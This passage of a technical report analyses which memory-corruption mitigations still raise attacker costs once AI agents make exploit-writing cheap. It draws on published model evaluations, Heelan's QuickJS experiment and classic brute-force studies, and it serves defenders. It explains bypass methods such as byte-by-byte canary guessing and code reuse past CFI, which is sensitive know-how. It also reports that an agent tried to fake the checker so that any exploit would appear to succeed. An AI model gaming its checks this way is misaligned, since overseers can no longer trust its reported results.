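# Which software mitigations still hold when attacker effort becomes nearly free

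## How memory bugs become attacks, and what mitigations do about it

A mitigation is a defence that makes a software flaw harder or impossible to exploit without fixing the flaw itself. Every current operating system, browser and phone has many of them, added one at a time over some thirty years because nobody has managed to find all the flaws before attackers do. The Linux kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and limits what every other program can do. Security bugs in it survive for five years on average, according to the Linux developer Kees Cook in *Linux Kernel Self-Protection* (2017), and mitigations are meant to protect against them until they are fixed.

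Some mitigations remove something an attack needs, while others mostly make the attack slow and laborious. For a long time the difference mattered little, because few people could do the work at all. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, read the results and try again, now do much of it, so anyone deciding which defences to keep relying on needs to know which kind each one is.

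A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. It is a vulnerability if somebody can use it to make the program do what its security rules forbid, and an exploit is the working input or program that does so. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are separate skills, and an attack needs both, according to a review of AI hacking ability by the research group Epoch AI. Whether a countermeasure counts as a mitigation depends partly on who applies it. CyBOK's *Software Security*, a reference text for the field, gives the example of a check that a program stays inside an array. A language designer can build the check into the language (prevention), a tester can use it to expose bugs (detection), or somebody can add it to the deployed program to block attacks (mitigation).

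### Twenty-four bytes in a sixteen-byte space

Most of the mitigations in this report deal with memory corruption. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C or C++, which leave it to the programmer to check that data fits the space reserved for it. The hardware also provides little protection. Portland State University's course notes *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* trace part of the problem to a decades-old decision to keep code and data in the same memory, with nothing to mark which bytes are instructions and which are user input.

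Suppose a program reserves a 16-byte buffer for a user's name and copies in the input without checking its length. If somebody sends 24 bytes, the first 16 fill the buffer and the other eight overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The program may just crash or carry on with corrupted data. But the buffer may be on the stack, the region where a program keeps the working data of each function it is running. The stack also holds return addresses, the locations in the code where the program resumes when a function ends. An address takes up eight bytes on a 64-bit machine, so if the return address lies right after the buffer, the sender's last eight bytes replace it and determine where the program goes when the function ends.

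The other common kind of memory bug is the use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory but keeps the old pointer (a stored address) and uses it again after the memory holds other data, possibly the attacker's.

### From a crash to a takeover

*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) sets out the standard model of how a memory bug becomes an attack, simplified here to four stages. First, the attacker triggers the memory error, which by itself usually just crashes the program. Second, they turn the error into a reliable way to read or write memory that should be out of bounds. Third, they use that access to take control of the program, typically by changing a stored code address so that execution goes somewhere new. Finally, they carry out their goal, such as stealing data or gaining administrator rights.

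Real attacks are less orderly. Attackers can use one corrupted pointer to corrupt another, so they repeat the early stages several times. *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) criticises the 2013 model for this reason and replaces it with a graph, in which each step gives the attacker a new capability or piece of knowledge and may lead back to an earlier point. Attackers can also skip the third stage, in what is called a data-only attack. For example, if a variable in memory records whether the user is an administrator, the attacker only needs to change that variable, and the program then follows its normal course to the wrong result.

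In a test by the AI company Anthropic, models crashed programs far more often than they took control of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control of the program's flow. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the first step between 150 and 175 times, the second about 100 times and the third once. Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, produced 595 crashes on the first two steps and gained full control on ten targets. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, but Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

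### What stands in the attacker's way

Much of that distance is the work of mitigations. It helps to follow the 24-byte name through them.

The overflow first runs into the stack canary, a secret value between a function's buffers and its return address. The program checks the value before the function returns and halts if it has changed. In the example, the eight surplus bytes now land on the canary, and the sender must know the secret to get further. But Szekeres and colleagues point out that a canary only detects an overflow that runs through it. It misses a write that lands directly on the return address, which some indexing errors allow.

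Attackers who gained control of the return address used to send machine code along with their data and direct the program to it. W^X, the rule that memory may be writable or executable but not both, blocks this because bytes that arrive as data never run as code. The processor enforces the rule with almost no slowdown. Attackers responded by chaining together short fragments of code already present in the program. Browsers also have to relax the rule, because they translate JavaScript into machine code on the fly and so must write memory that they are about to execute.

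To reuse code, an attacker must know where it is. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places a program's code and data at random positions in memory, and KASLR does the same for the kernel. Carlini and colleagues say that under KASLR, even an attacker who can write anywhere in kernel memory cannot tell what the write will hit. Such an attacker needs a second flaw, an information leak, which reveals memory contents such as a secret address. Guessing a kernel address is risky because a wrong guess may crash the machine, and Cook notes that defenders find crashes very noticeable.

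An attacker who knows the addresses still has to make the program jump to one of them. Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks that a program jumps only to destinations its code allows. A shadow stack covers return addresses by keeping a protected second copy of them. The machine compares the two copies on each return, so the overwritten address in the example no longer matches. Burow, Zhang and Payer switched canaries off for their analysis in *Shining Light On Shadow Stacks* (2018) because they considered canaries strictly weaker than shadow stacks. They also left data-only attacks out of scope, since those change no code address.

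Memory tagging is the newest of these mitigations on consumer devices, and it acts the earliest, at the bad access itself. The hardware attaches a label to each block of memory and to each pointer, and allows an access only when the two match. If the buffer and the memory next to it have different labels, the copy fails at the seventeenth byte. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, announced in September 2025 after about five years of work, keeps checks of this kind permanently on.

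When other mitigations fail and an attacker takes over a program, a sandbox still limits what that program can do. The part of a browser that interprets web pages, for example, runs with very little access to the user's files. On Linux, seccomp reduces the number of kernel functions a program may call. *Kernel Self-Protection*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that kernel bugs the program cannot reach are less useful to an attacker who controls it. To escape, the attacker generally needs another vulnerability, either in the sandbox or in the kernel.

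All of these protections are conditional. Jacobs and colleagues collect defences that failed when something around them changed. For example, rewriting part of a CFI-protected C or C++ program in Rust, a memory-safe language, can make the program easier to attack. A memory error in the remaining unsafe code can overwrite a code address that belongs to the Rust part, an attack that Rust and CFI each stop when used alone.

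### Why partial protection was good enough

No memory-corruption exploit would work if every memory access stayed inside the right object during that object's lifetime. Szekeres and colleagues found that attempts to add this property to existing C programs made them too slow. SoftBound, which enforces only the spatial half of it (no access beyond an object's bounds), added 67% to running time on average, while defences that added more than about 10% seldom came into wide use. They also considered it unrealistic to rewrite billions of lines of old code in safer languages. Manufacturers therefore shipped faster defences that gave only partial protection.

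They could live with them because few people were able to get through. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 2026), attributes much of the safety of ordinary software to "a scarcity of elite attention". Exploit developers had to master obscure, tedious subjects. For a while these included the memory layout of font libraries, because font code handles a lot of untrusted data and gave attackers the control they needed. People willing to learn such things spent their time on browsers and phones because the rewards were there. Routers, printers and hospital systems stayed fairly safe because they attracted little interest.

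Market prices fit this account. In 2024 the exploit buyer Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for some attacks on previously unknown flaws, and CXOToday's *Zero-day Exploits Get Costlier* attributed the rise in prices to better-protected products. Apple used the same reasoning in its case for memory tagging. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company says spyware makers use chains of exploits that "cost millions of dollars" against a very small number of people. CyberScoop reported that Apple's new protection was supposed to make such chains "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain". A mitigation with that aim can succeed without being unbreakable, as long as exploits remain too expensive for most attackers. Carlini and colleagues have since reported that Mythos Preview built a Linux kernel exploit from a published bug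 for under $1,000.

### The work factor

Measuring a defence by the effort needed to defeat it is an older idea than any of these mechanisms. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder took it from analysts of physical security, who called it "work factor". It compares the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker.

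"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" uses the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing one guess every ten seconds at a terminal would need about 53 days without a break to try them all, and a designer might reasonably call that adequate. A computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second, which makes the same password a negligible defence.

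However, Saltzer and Schroeder did not think the principle carried over well to computers. For many protection mechanisms, nobody can calculate a work factor, because a systematic attack may be logically impossible. Attackers have to defeat these mechanisms indirectly, for example by waiting for a hardware fault or searching for an implementation error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

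In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old stack overflow in the operating system FreeBSD. A canary, a secret value that the attacker must guess, should have made this very difficult. But the compiler setting in use added canaries only to functions with a certain type of buffer, and this buffer was of another type, so the function had none. FreeBSD did not randomise the kernel's position in memory either. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have judged the bug unexploitable from reading the code. The main effort in the attack was noticing that these defences were absent, which takes patient reading of large amounts of code that agents can do cheaply.

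### Friction and hard barriers

In the same article, Carlini and colleagues distinguish between mitigations that work mainly through friction and those that impose hard barriers. Friction protects by making an attack more work, so more effort alone can overcome it, whereas a hard barrier denies the attacker something that effort alone does not supply. They write that mitigations based on friction "may become considerably weaker" against attackers with AI models, because models run in large numbers get through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain important, and give KASLR and W^X as examples. The passage names no mitigation that works mainly through friction, which makes it harder to use for sorting other defences.

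Mathias Payer, who worked on both the 2013 model and the shadow-stack study, goes further in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (April 2026). He writes that AI agents "render tedious mitigations useless" because they can act on feedback. In 2025 people mostly asked a chatbot to read a file and report bugs, and much of what came back was wrong. An agent can run the program, check whether a suspected flaw is reachable and causes a crash, and use the result of each attempt to adjust the crashing input until it gets past the mitigations. Payer expects exploits to become a cheap commodity and thinks agents give attackers the advantage for now. His post is short and reports no measurements, so "useless" rests on his judgement as someone who has spent years designing and testing such defences.

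An acquaintance of Ptacek's at a large vendor told him that layered defences would keep exploits difficult even after agents had made vulnerabilities easy to find. But Ptacek suspects that, for an agent, getting through several layers means solving the same problem a few times.

Mitigations are harder to sort than the two labels suggest. In 2017 Cook divided kernel defences into probabilistic ones, which depend on a secret, and deterministic ones, which always block the attacker. He put KASLR with canaries in the weaker, probabilistic group and called it "contentious" because attackers had so many ways to learn the secret. Anthropic instead groups it with W^X as a hard barrier. Anthropic's results also point both ways. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found remotely triggerable flaws, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them.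 Starting from an ordinary user account, it exploited the kernel in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four vulnerabilities, and in some of these it got past KASLR by finding another bug. If an agent can also search for whatever a hard barrier withholds, which mitigations still stop an attacker, and how could a defender tell?

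## Working out which of the attacker's costs a mitigation raises

A mitigation that mostly adds hours of skilled work to an attack is worth about as much as those hours, which AI agents have made cheaper. The price of labour may hardly matter if the mitigation instead imposes something else, such as the need for a second flaw or the risk of a visible failure. There are now some figures on how much cheaper the labour has become.

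### The price of finding bugs and writing exploits

Anthropic has published the most detailed prices. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The runs found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections, along with several dozen less serious findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the real price is the total for all the runs. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

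Exploits for flaws that are already public cost less. Mythos Preview built a Linux kernel exploit in half a day for under $1,000. A harder exploit, which needed a second flaw, took under a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues chose these two from a larger batch. They gave the model a list of 100 known kernel flaws, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts on those succeeded.

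Windows is a harder target because Microsoft does not publish the source code. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview 21 recently patched flaws in the Windows kernel. It crashed the system through 18 of them for about $2,200, or $120 each, and turned eight into a full takeover from an ordinary user account for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Mitigations are meant to make it harder to get from a crash to control, and a takeover still costs about sixteen times as much as a crash, but $2,000 is within reach of a very small criminal group. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to exploitation, using ratings that estimate how much trouble a flaw would give a human researcher. The model crashed Windows through 13 of those 14 and took it over through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

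Success rates have also risen quickly. In Anthropic's test on the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview wrote 181. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports a 250-trial version of the test in which the new model wrote 245 working exploits, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test leaves out the browser's process sandbox and its other outer defences, so it measures only how easy the first part of a browser attack has become. Taking over someone's computer through Firefox would also require getting past those defences.

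A benchmark called ExploitBench leaves more of the defences on. It tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with ASLR, stack canaries and an inner sandbox around the engine's memory enabled. Mythos 5.1 managed to run its own code in 222 of 410 runs. OpenAI reported that month that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the same benchmark.

The September system card reports that the new model matches or beats its predecessor on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task, but it gives no dollar prices for exploits. OpenAI also says Astra uses significantly fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for) than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these numbers come from companies testing their own models, but Epoch AI, using its own index of cyber benchmarks, also concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit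 flaws.

These prices all assume an attacker who can use the model without its safeguards. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and sells the same model to everyone else as Fable 5.1, with filters that pass flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on most interfaces. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, Opus 4.8 wrote only two of the Firefox exploits even with its safeguards off, compared with eight for Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 never completed a Windows takeover. An attacker who depends on a public service therefore pays more than these prices or achieves less.

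Planning around that gap would be unwise. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they expected models of Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to twelve months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis from that spring, put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. Mitigations that depend on new hardware take much longer than that to reach most users.

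### The QuickJS experiment

None of these figures isolates what a particular mitigation adds to the cost. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan kept the target and the flaw fixed and varied the defences.

His target was QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter of about 74,000 lines of C. An agent he had built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found an unpublished use-after-free flaw in it. He gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the bug report, an input that triggered the flaw, and standard debugging tools, and asked them for a working exploit. He gave them no advice about QuickJS or exploitation. According to *Anamnesis*, his technical write-up, each model usually had ten runs per scenario, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, or about $30 for Opus 4.5.

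Heelan kept ASLR and W^X on throughout and added other defences one at a time, starting with full RELRO, which makes the program's table of library addresses read-only, followed by CFI, a shadow stack and a sandbox. He also varied the goal. In some scenarios the exploit had to connect back to an outside server, and in one of these it also could not rely on a hard-coded memory layout, so that it would still work if the compiler or library version changed.

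The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios (the write-up lists seven set-ups), most in less than an hour. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in all but two. Heelan never gave Opus 4.5 one of those two, the hardest task, because he had seen it struggle with similar ones. He warns that ten runs are too few to rank the models.

ASLR made little difference to the outcome. Both models turned the flaw into a general tool for reading and changing the program's memory, which let them look up the addresses that ASLR was hiding. An attacker whose flaw allowed less would have needed a second flaw to find those addresses.

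In the hardest task, GPT-5.2 had to write a given string to a given file with all of the following in place:

- ASLR
- W^X
- full RELRO
- fine-grained CFI on the QuickJS program
- a shadow stack enforced by the processor
- a seccomp sandbox that stopped it from starting a command shell
- a build of QuickJS without any of its functions for using files or the operating system

Heelan doubled the token limit and ran four agents in parallel. One of them succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, and all four together cost close to $150. The successful agent chained seven function calls through a part of the standard C library that the CFI did not cover. Heelan had not seen the approach written down, though he would not be surprised if professional exploit developers knew it.

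For comparison, the fastest exploit in the easiest scenario took about half an hour and 6 million tokens. With the extra defences and a harder goal, the agent therefore needed about eight times as many tokens and six times as long. For a human expert, that increase might have meant weeks instead of days, but it raised the cost of running the agent only from a few dollars to tens of dollars. The result fits Ptacek's suspicion about layered defences.

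Heelan cautions that QuickJS has at least ten times less code and complexity than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so success against it does not prove that the models would succeed against a browser. The ExploitBench results on Chrome's engine have since removed much of this doubt, although the models in that benchmark were given known flaws and the patches for them.

His other caveat is that the agents broke none of the protections in a new way. They used known gaps in how real systems deploy them, such as the library that the CFI left uncovered. Anthropic likewise wrote in September that it had yet to see novel offensive capability from Mythos 5.1. This is reassuring about the defences' design, but much less so about their deployment. Heelan points out that human exploit developers use the same gaps and seldom invent a new way past a mitigation for each exploit. If a gap was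 tolerable because few people had the patience to find and exploit it, the agents have removed that reason.

### Which kinds of work become cheap

Heelan uses "industrialisation" to mean that an organisation's output is limited by how many tokens it can buy, and no longer by how many hackers it employs. He thinks a task must meet two conditions to be industrialised. First, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which requires a suitable environment, the right tools and a model good enough to learn from what happens. Second, there must be a fast and accurate automatic check of whether the agent has succeeded.

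Exploit-writing meets both conditions unusually well, because an exploit can be tested by running it. QuickJS, for example, has no means of opening a network connection, so if a connection arrives after an exploit runs, the exploit worked.

The check still has to be robust. In one run, GPT-5.2 tried to install a fake version of the software the checker relied on, so that the checker would report success whatever the exploit did. But an attacker can write a good check once and reuse it, and Heelan says his budget was eventually the limit in his experiments.

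Heelan adds a third property, that the work can be done offline, and it matters more than the other two for judging mitigations. An agent writing an exploit can practise on the attacker's own copy of the software, where failures have no consequences and nobody sees them. Breaking into a network, moving through it, staying there and getting data out all require some searching in the real environment, where one wrong action may be noticed and end the operation. Heelan says he can infer less about this kind of work from his experiments, because spending more on tokens does not give the attacker more attempts.

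He suggests watching for a company that sells agents able to fully automate the work of site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. Like intruders, these engineers work in systems where one mistake can be final, such as deleting the main database. If the agents use general-purpose models, the same models can probably do much of an intruder's work. In January he knew of no such company.

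Agents have made some progress on live work since then. IAPS cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small company networks with weak security on its own. The model did not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. These results show that agents can carry out long attacks, but the model could start again from the beginning ten times, which an alert defender of a real network would not normally allow. The institute also found that using more tokens improved results, by up to 59% when it raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million. Spending more on tokens can therefore improve some live work too, at least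 where mistakes do not end the attempt.

### Where people were still needed

The best evidence that attacker effort is not nearly free comes from Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues' October 2026 paper, *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*. They used agents and automated testing to find around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel. They turned one of them, a flaw in which the kernel frees the same memory twice, into an exploit that won a $10,000 bounty from Google.

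The agent needed human help to complete the exploit. One of the kernel's hardening checks detected the second free and killed the process before the agent could exploit it. The agent tried for two days to get around this check and failed. A human expert then read the code and found a way to delay the second free using an unrelated part of the kernel, after which the agent finished the exploit with KASLR and other defences on. The agent also kept choosing published techniques that could not work on this flaw and found this out only from the errors, whereas an expert could rule them out beforehand. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still need human expertise at critical steps.

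This is a single case, and it used Claude Opus 4.6, which by Carlini and colleagues' account almost never wrote exploits unaided. Mythos Preview had already exploited the Linux kernel without human help in April. The general conclusion therefore looks too strong, though the account of what went wrong is useful. The expert contributed only a better understanding of the kernel, not a secret or a second flaw. The hardening check was therefore friction, though more than this model could overcome in two days, and a stronger model might need less time.

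Tests of stronger models have had mixed results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws, but it left most of the challenges rated medium or hard unsolved and solved none in the top category. Both accounts can be true, because "many" well-protected systems can still be a minority of those that matter.

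The premise therefore holds for one large part of an attack. Turning a given flaw in widely used software into an exploit now costs from tens of dollars to a few thousand. Finding a usable flaw in the best-protected systems costs much more and may fail. Xiao and colleagues note that a real campaign has other expenses, including finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

### Five costs

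A mitigation can require an attacker to do more offline work, make more live attempts, find further vulnerabilities or reachable interfaces, or break an assumption. Abundant labour affects these requirements very differently.

The cost of offline labour falls most directly. This labour includes working without source code, learning an unfamiliar memory layout, and searching a large program for the few functions that a CFI check still allows. In both the Windows and QuickJS results, agents did such work for modest sums. An attacker also pays for it only once, so a $2,000 exploit used on a thousand machines running the same software comes to $2 per machine. Defenders should assume that this kind of protection will keep losing value as models improve.

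Attempts on a live target stay risky for the attacker as long as failure has consequences. If an attacker must guess a secret on the real machine, such as a canary or a random address that they cannot read, a wrong guess may crash the program and alert somebody. An agent can prepare the guess with less effort, but a failed guess is just as visible. This protection disappears if the service restarts by itself after each crash, keeps the same secret and has nobody reading its logs, because the attacker can then keep guessing as freely as on their own copy.

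Sandboxes and KASLR both force an attacker to find further vulnerabilities, and how hard that is depends on how many are left. An attacker with abundant labour can search more easily but cannot find flaws that do not exist. Mythos Preview got through the Linux kernel's defences from a user account but not from outside the machine. The same mitigations can therefore stop one attacker but not another, depending on where each starts.

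An attacker also needs an interface through which to reach the flawed code. The two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail, including the one that cost under $1,000, both require a network-administration permission that most hardened machines withhold. On those machines the exploits do not work, however little they cost to write. The attacker is then back to searching for a flaw, this time in code they can reach. But removing interfaces helps only if the attacker cannot achieve their goal through those that remain. In Heelan's hardest task, the sandbox prevented the program from starting a shell but still let it write a file, which was the goal.

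Finally, some defences rest on an assumption that an attacker would have to break. A digital signature, for example, assumes that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a useful time. More ordinary effort does not help an attacker solve it, although a new mathematical discovery would. In practice, attackers look for mistakes in the surrounding code, and that search now takes less effort. Mythos Preview found implementation errors in widely used cryptography libraries that would allow somebody to forge certificates or decrypt messages. It also found a memory flaw in a program for running virtual machines, written in a memory-safe language. The flaw was in one of the small parts where the language lets programmers switch the safety rules off. The model could not turn it into a working exploit, but the case shows that a program's safety can depend heavily on exceptions most of its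 users don't know about.

Many mitigations impose more than one of these costs, which helps explain why experts disagree about KASLR. An attacker who can find an information leak needs only that one extra vulnerability to get past KASLR, while an attacker who can't has to guess kernel addresses on the live system. Cook had the first attacker in mind, and Carlini and colleagues had the second.

W^X reliably blocks injected code, and in that sense it is a hard barrier. But attackers reuse the program's own code instead, and finding the right pieces is work they can do offline. Heelan's agents faced W^X in every scenario, and it stopped none of them. A defender therefore needs to consider the easiest way past a mitigation as well as the route it blocks.

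### An illustration with numbers

A simple formula shows why live attempts behave so differently from offline work. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until an attack succeeds. Let *c* be the cost of labour for each try, *d* the chance that the defender notices it, *L* the attacker's loss if that happens, and *p* the chance that a try succeeds. *L* might include the exploit itself, since a defender who captures it can have the flaw fixed. Each try costs *c* + *d* × *L* on average, and the attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average, so the expected cost is roughly

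(*c* + *d* × *L*) / *p*

In this invented example, each try has a 1 in 256 chance of success, the chance of guessing eight random bits. AI agents cut the labour cost of each try from $100 to 10 cents. In one case, nobody notices the tries. In the other, each try carries a 1% risk of losing an exploit worth $50,000, so *d* × *L* is $500.

| | Labour at $100 per try | Labour at $0.10 per try |
|---|---|---|
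| Nobody notices failures | $25,600 | about $26 |
| Expected loss of $500 per try | $153,600 | about $128,000 |

When labour becomes a thousand times cheaper, the cost of the attack also falls a thousandfold if nobody notices failures, but only by about a sixth if failures carry a risk. Once *c* is far below *d* × *L*, further cuts in labour cost barely change the cost of the attack. The defender can then do more to raise it by noticing attempts more often or by making each one less likely to work.

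The formula assumes that an attacker can absorb the loss and carry on. If detection after a failed try ends the attack for good, the chance of ever succeeding is *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*), which does not depend on the price of labour. With *p* at 1/256, the attacker has less than a 1% chance of getting in if the defender notices half of the failures, and about a 28% chance if the defender notices 1% of them.

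Labour can still lower the cost of an attack by raising *p*, however. Cheng and colleagues point out that an exploit may get only one attempt in a real attack, so reliability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell. For one flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a plan that an experienced researcher had discussed with an earlier exploit's author and dismissed as too complex. In the illustration, raising *p* from 1/256 to 0.9 would cut the cost of the attack from about $128,000 to $556, without changing the risk of each try. Whether offline work can do that depends on where the uncertainty comes from. An agent can practise on a copy until it can handle an awkward memory layout, but that practice does not reveal a secret that the real machine generates at random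 when it starts.

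## Calculating the odds against random addresses, canaries and memory tags

Canaries, randomised addresses and memory tags all make an attack depend on a number the attacker does not know. Putting more work into a guess at a random number does not make it more likely to be right, so these defences should hold up well against AI agents. Their strength is also easy to calculate, which Saltzer and Schroeder thought impossible for many protection mechanisms. But the calculation holds only while guessing is the attacker's best option, and attackers have repeatedly found better ones.

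### How many guesses a secret takes

A secret of *b* random bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so a single guess succeeds with probability *p* = 1/2ᵇ. If the secret changes after every guess, the chance of at least one success in *n* guesses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that they all fail. The average number of guesses is then 1/*p*, or 2ᵇ, but success is never certain. For all but the smallest secrets, an attacker who has made 2ᵇ guesses still has about a 37% chance of having failed every time.

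A fixed secret is easier to guess because the attacker can rule out each wrong value. The right value is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the search takes about 2ᵇ⁻¹ guesses on average, half as many as when the secret is redrawn after every guess, and it always ends. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) worked this out for address layouts in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* and concluded that redrawing the layout, however often, adds at most one bit of security.

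### Sixteen bits in under four minutes

They also timed the guessing in practice, against the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine with PaX, a security patch that supplied both ASLR and W^X. Apache had no known overflow at the time, so they added one modelled on a flaw in an Oracle product.

The usual attack required the positions of both the stack and the standard C library, so attackers had to guess 40 random bits at once, or 25 if they could find the two positions separately. Shacham and colleagues found an attack that didn't need the stack's position, so they only had to guess the 16 random bits that PaX gave the library. The strength of a secret therefore depends on how many bits an attacker must guess in the easiest attack, and attackers can look for easier attacks offline.

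Each wrong guess crashed the process handling the request. Apache then started another with the same layout, so the attacker could continue down the list. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average to succeed, ranging from 29 to 810. It made roughly 150 guesses a second. The number of processes Apache would run at once limited that rate, so more attacker labour would not have increased it.

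Shacham and colleagues thought 32-bit Linux could offer at most 20 random bits without major changes, which would have lengthened the attack to about an hour. They recommended moving to 64-bit machines, where they expected at least 40 random bits. At 150 guesses a second, guessing a 40-bit secret would take more than a century on average.

Real systems fell short of that. In *Hacking Blind*, Bittau, Belay and colleagues (2014) counted 28 random bits on 64-bit Linux and only 16 on 64-bit Mac OS X. Guessing 28 bits at the same speed takes about ten days and causes some 134 million crashes. A patient attacker could wait that long, but the crashes would be hard to miss.

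### A canary guessed one byte at a time

A canary on 64-bit Linux has 64 bits, but its first byte is always zero, so 56 bits are unknown. Guessing all 56 at once would take about 36 quadrillion attempts on average, but Bittau and colleagues showed that an attacker can find a secret of this size in under a thousand guesses.

However, an overflow can stop partway through the canary and overwrite only one unknown byte. If the new byte equals the old one, the check passes and the server keeps running. Otherwise the process crashes. The attacker can therefore find the canary one byte at a time. With seven bytes of 256 possible values each, this takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 guesses, and about 900 on average.

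The same approach can recover a return address, which reveals where ASLR has placed the program. Bittau and colleagues report an average of 640 requests on 64-bit Linux, compared with 134 million for guessing the whole address at once. Their tool ran the complete attack automatically, without a copy of the target program. It needed 2,401 requests and about a minute against the web server nginx. The tool was 2,000 lines of ordinary code, so this kind of guessing took attackers little effort even without AI agents.

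The attack depends on how the service restarts. Many servers handle requests in copies of one parent process, so a crash in one copy does not stop the service. Each copy inherits the parent's canary and address layout, so after each crash the attacker can guess again at the same secrets.

### Keeping the odds intact

If the service draws a new canary after every crash, the attacker loses all progress with each wrong guess and has to get all seven bytes right in a row, which takes about 2⁵⁶ attempts on average. Redrawing adds far more protection here than the single bit that Shacham and colleagues calculated, because their result assumes that a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong.

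Bittau and colleagues recommend restarting the program after a crash instead of copying the parent, which redraws both the addresses and the canary. Windows already does this because it has no equivalent way of copying a process. *DynaGuard* (Petsios, 2015) makes a smaller change, redrawing only the canary in each new process. It also replaces the canaries already on the inherited stack, because the program would otherwise treat the old values as signs of an attack. A canary redrawn on each connection later stopped an AI agent in one run of the CyberBinGym benchmark.

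Limiting restarts slows the guessing. One proposal, from the Linux security patch grsecurity, is a 30-second delay after a crash. The table compares that delay with the speed of the 2004 attack.

| What the attacker has to guess | Average guesses | At 150 a second | At one every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit address, fixed | 32,768 | under 4 minutes | 11 days |
| 28-bit address, fixed | 134 million | 10 days | 128 years |
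| 56-bit canary, fixed, byte by byte | about 900 | 6 seconds | 7.5 hours |
| 56-bit canary, redrawn after each crash | 72 quadrillion | 15 million years | about 70 billion years |

The delay does little to protect a canary that the attacker can guess byte by byte. A faster version of Bittau and colleagues' nginx attack needed about 1,000 requests, which would take roughly eight hours with the delay, and they warn that a small site might not notice it overnight. Delays also let anyone who can crash the service keep it down.

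Defenders therefore have to treat crashes as an alarm. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this could work, because no administrator could diagnose the problem within 216 seconds and an automatic shutdown would let attackers take an online shop offline whenever they liked. If the alarm went off at ten crashes a minute, an attacker could cause nine a minute and still find a 16-bit secret in two and a half days on average.

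Most of this pessimism comes from the size of the secret. Someone guessing a fixed 28-bit address at 150 tries a second has only about a 5% chance of success after a full day, and causes 13 million crashes in that time. An administrator who checks the logs once a day would usually notice the attack before it succeeded, provided the attacker can't alter them. Nginx recorded each crash, but Bittau and colleagues noticed that its worker processes kept the log file open, so an intruder could have erased the evidence.

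### One chance in sixteen

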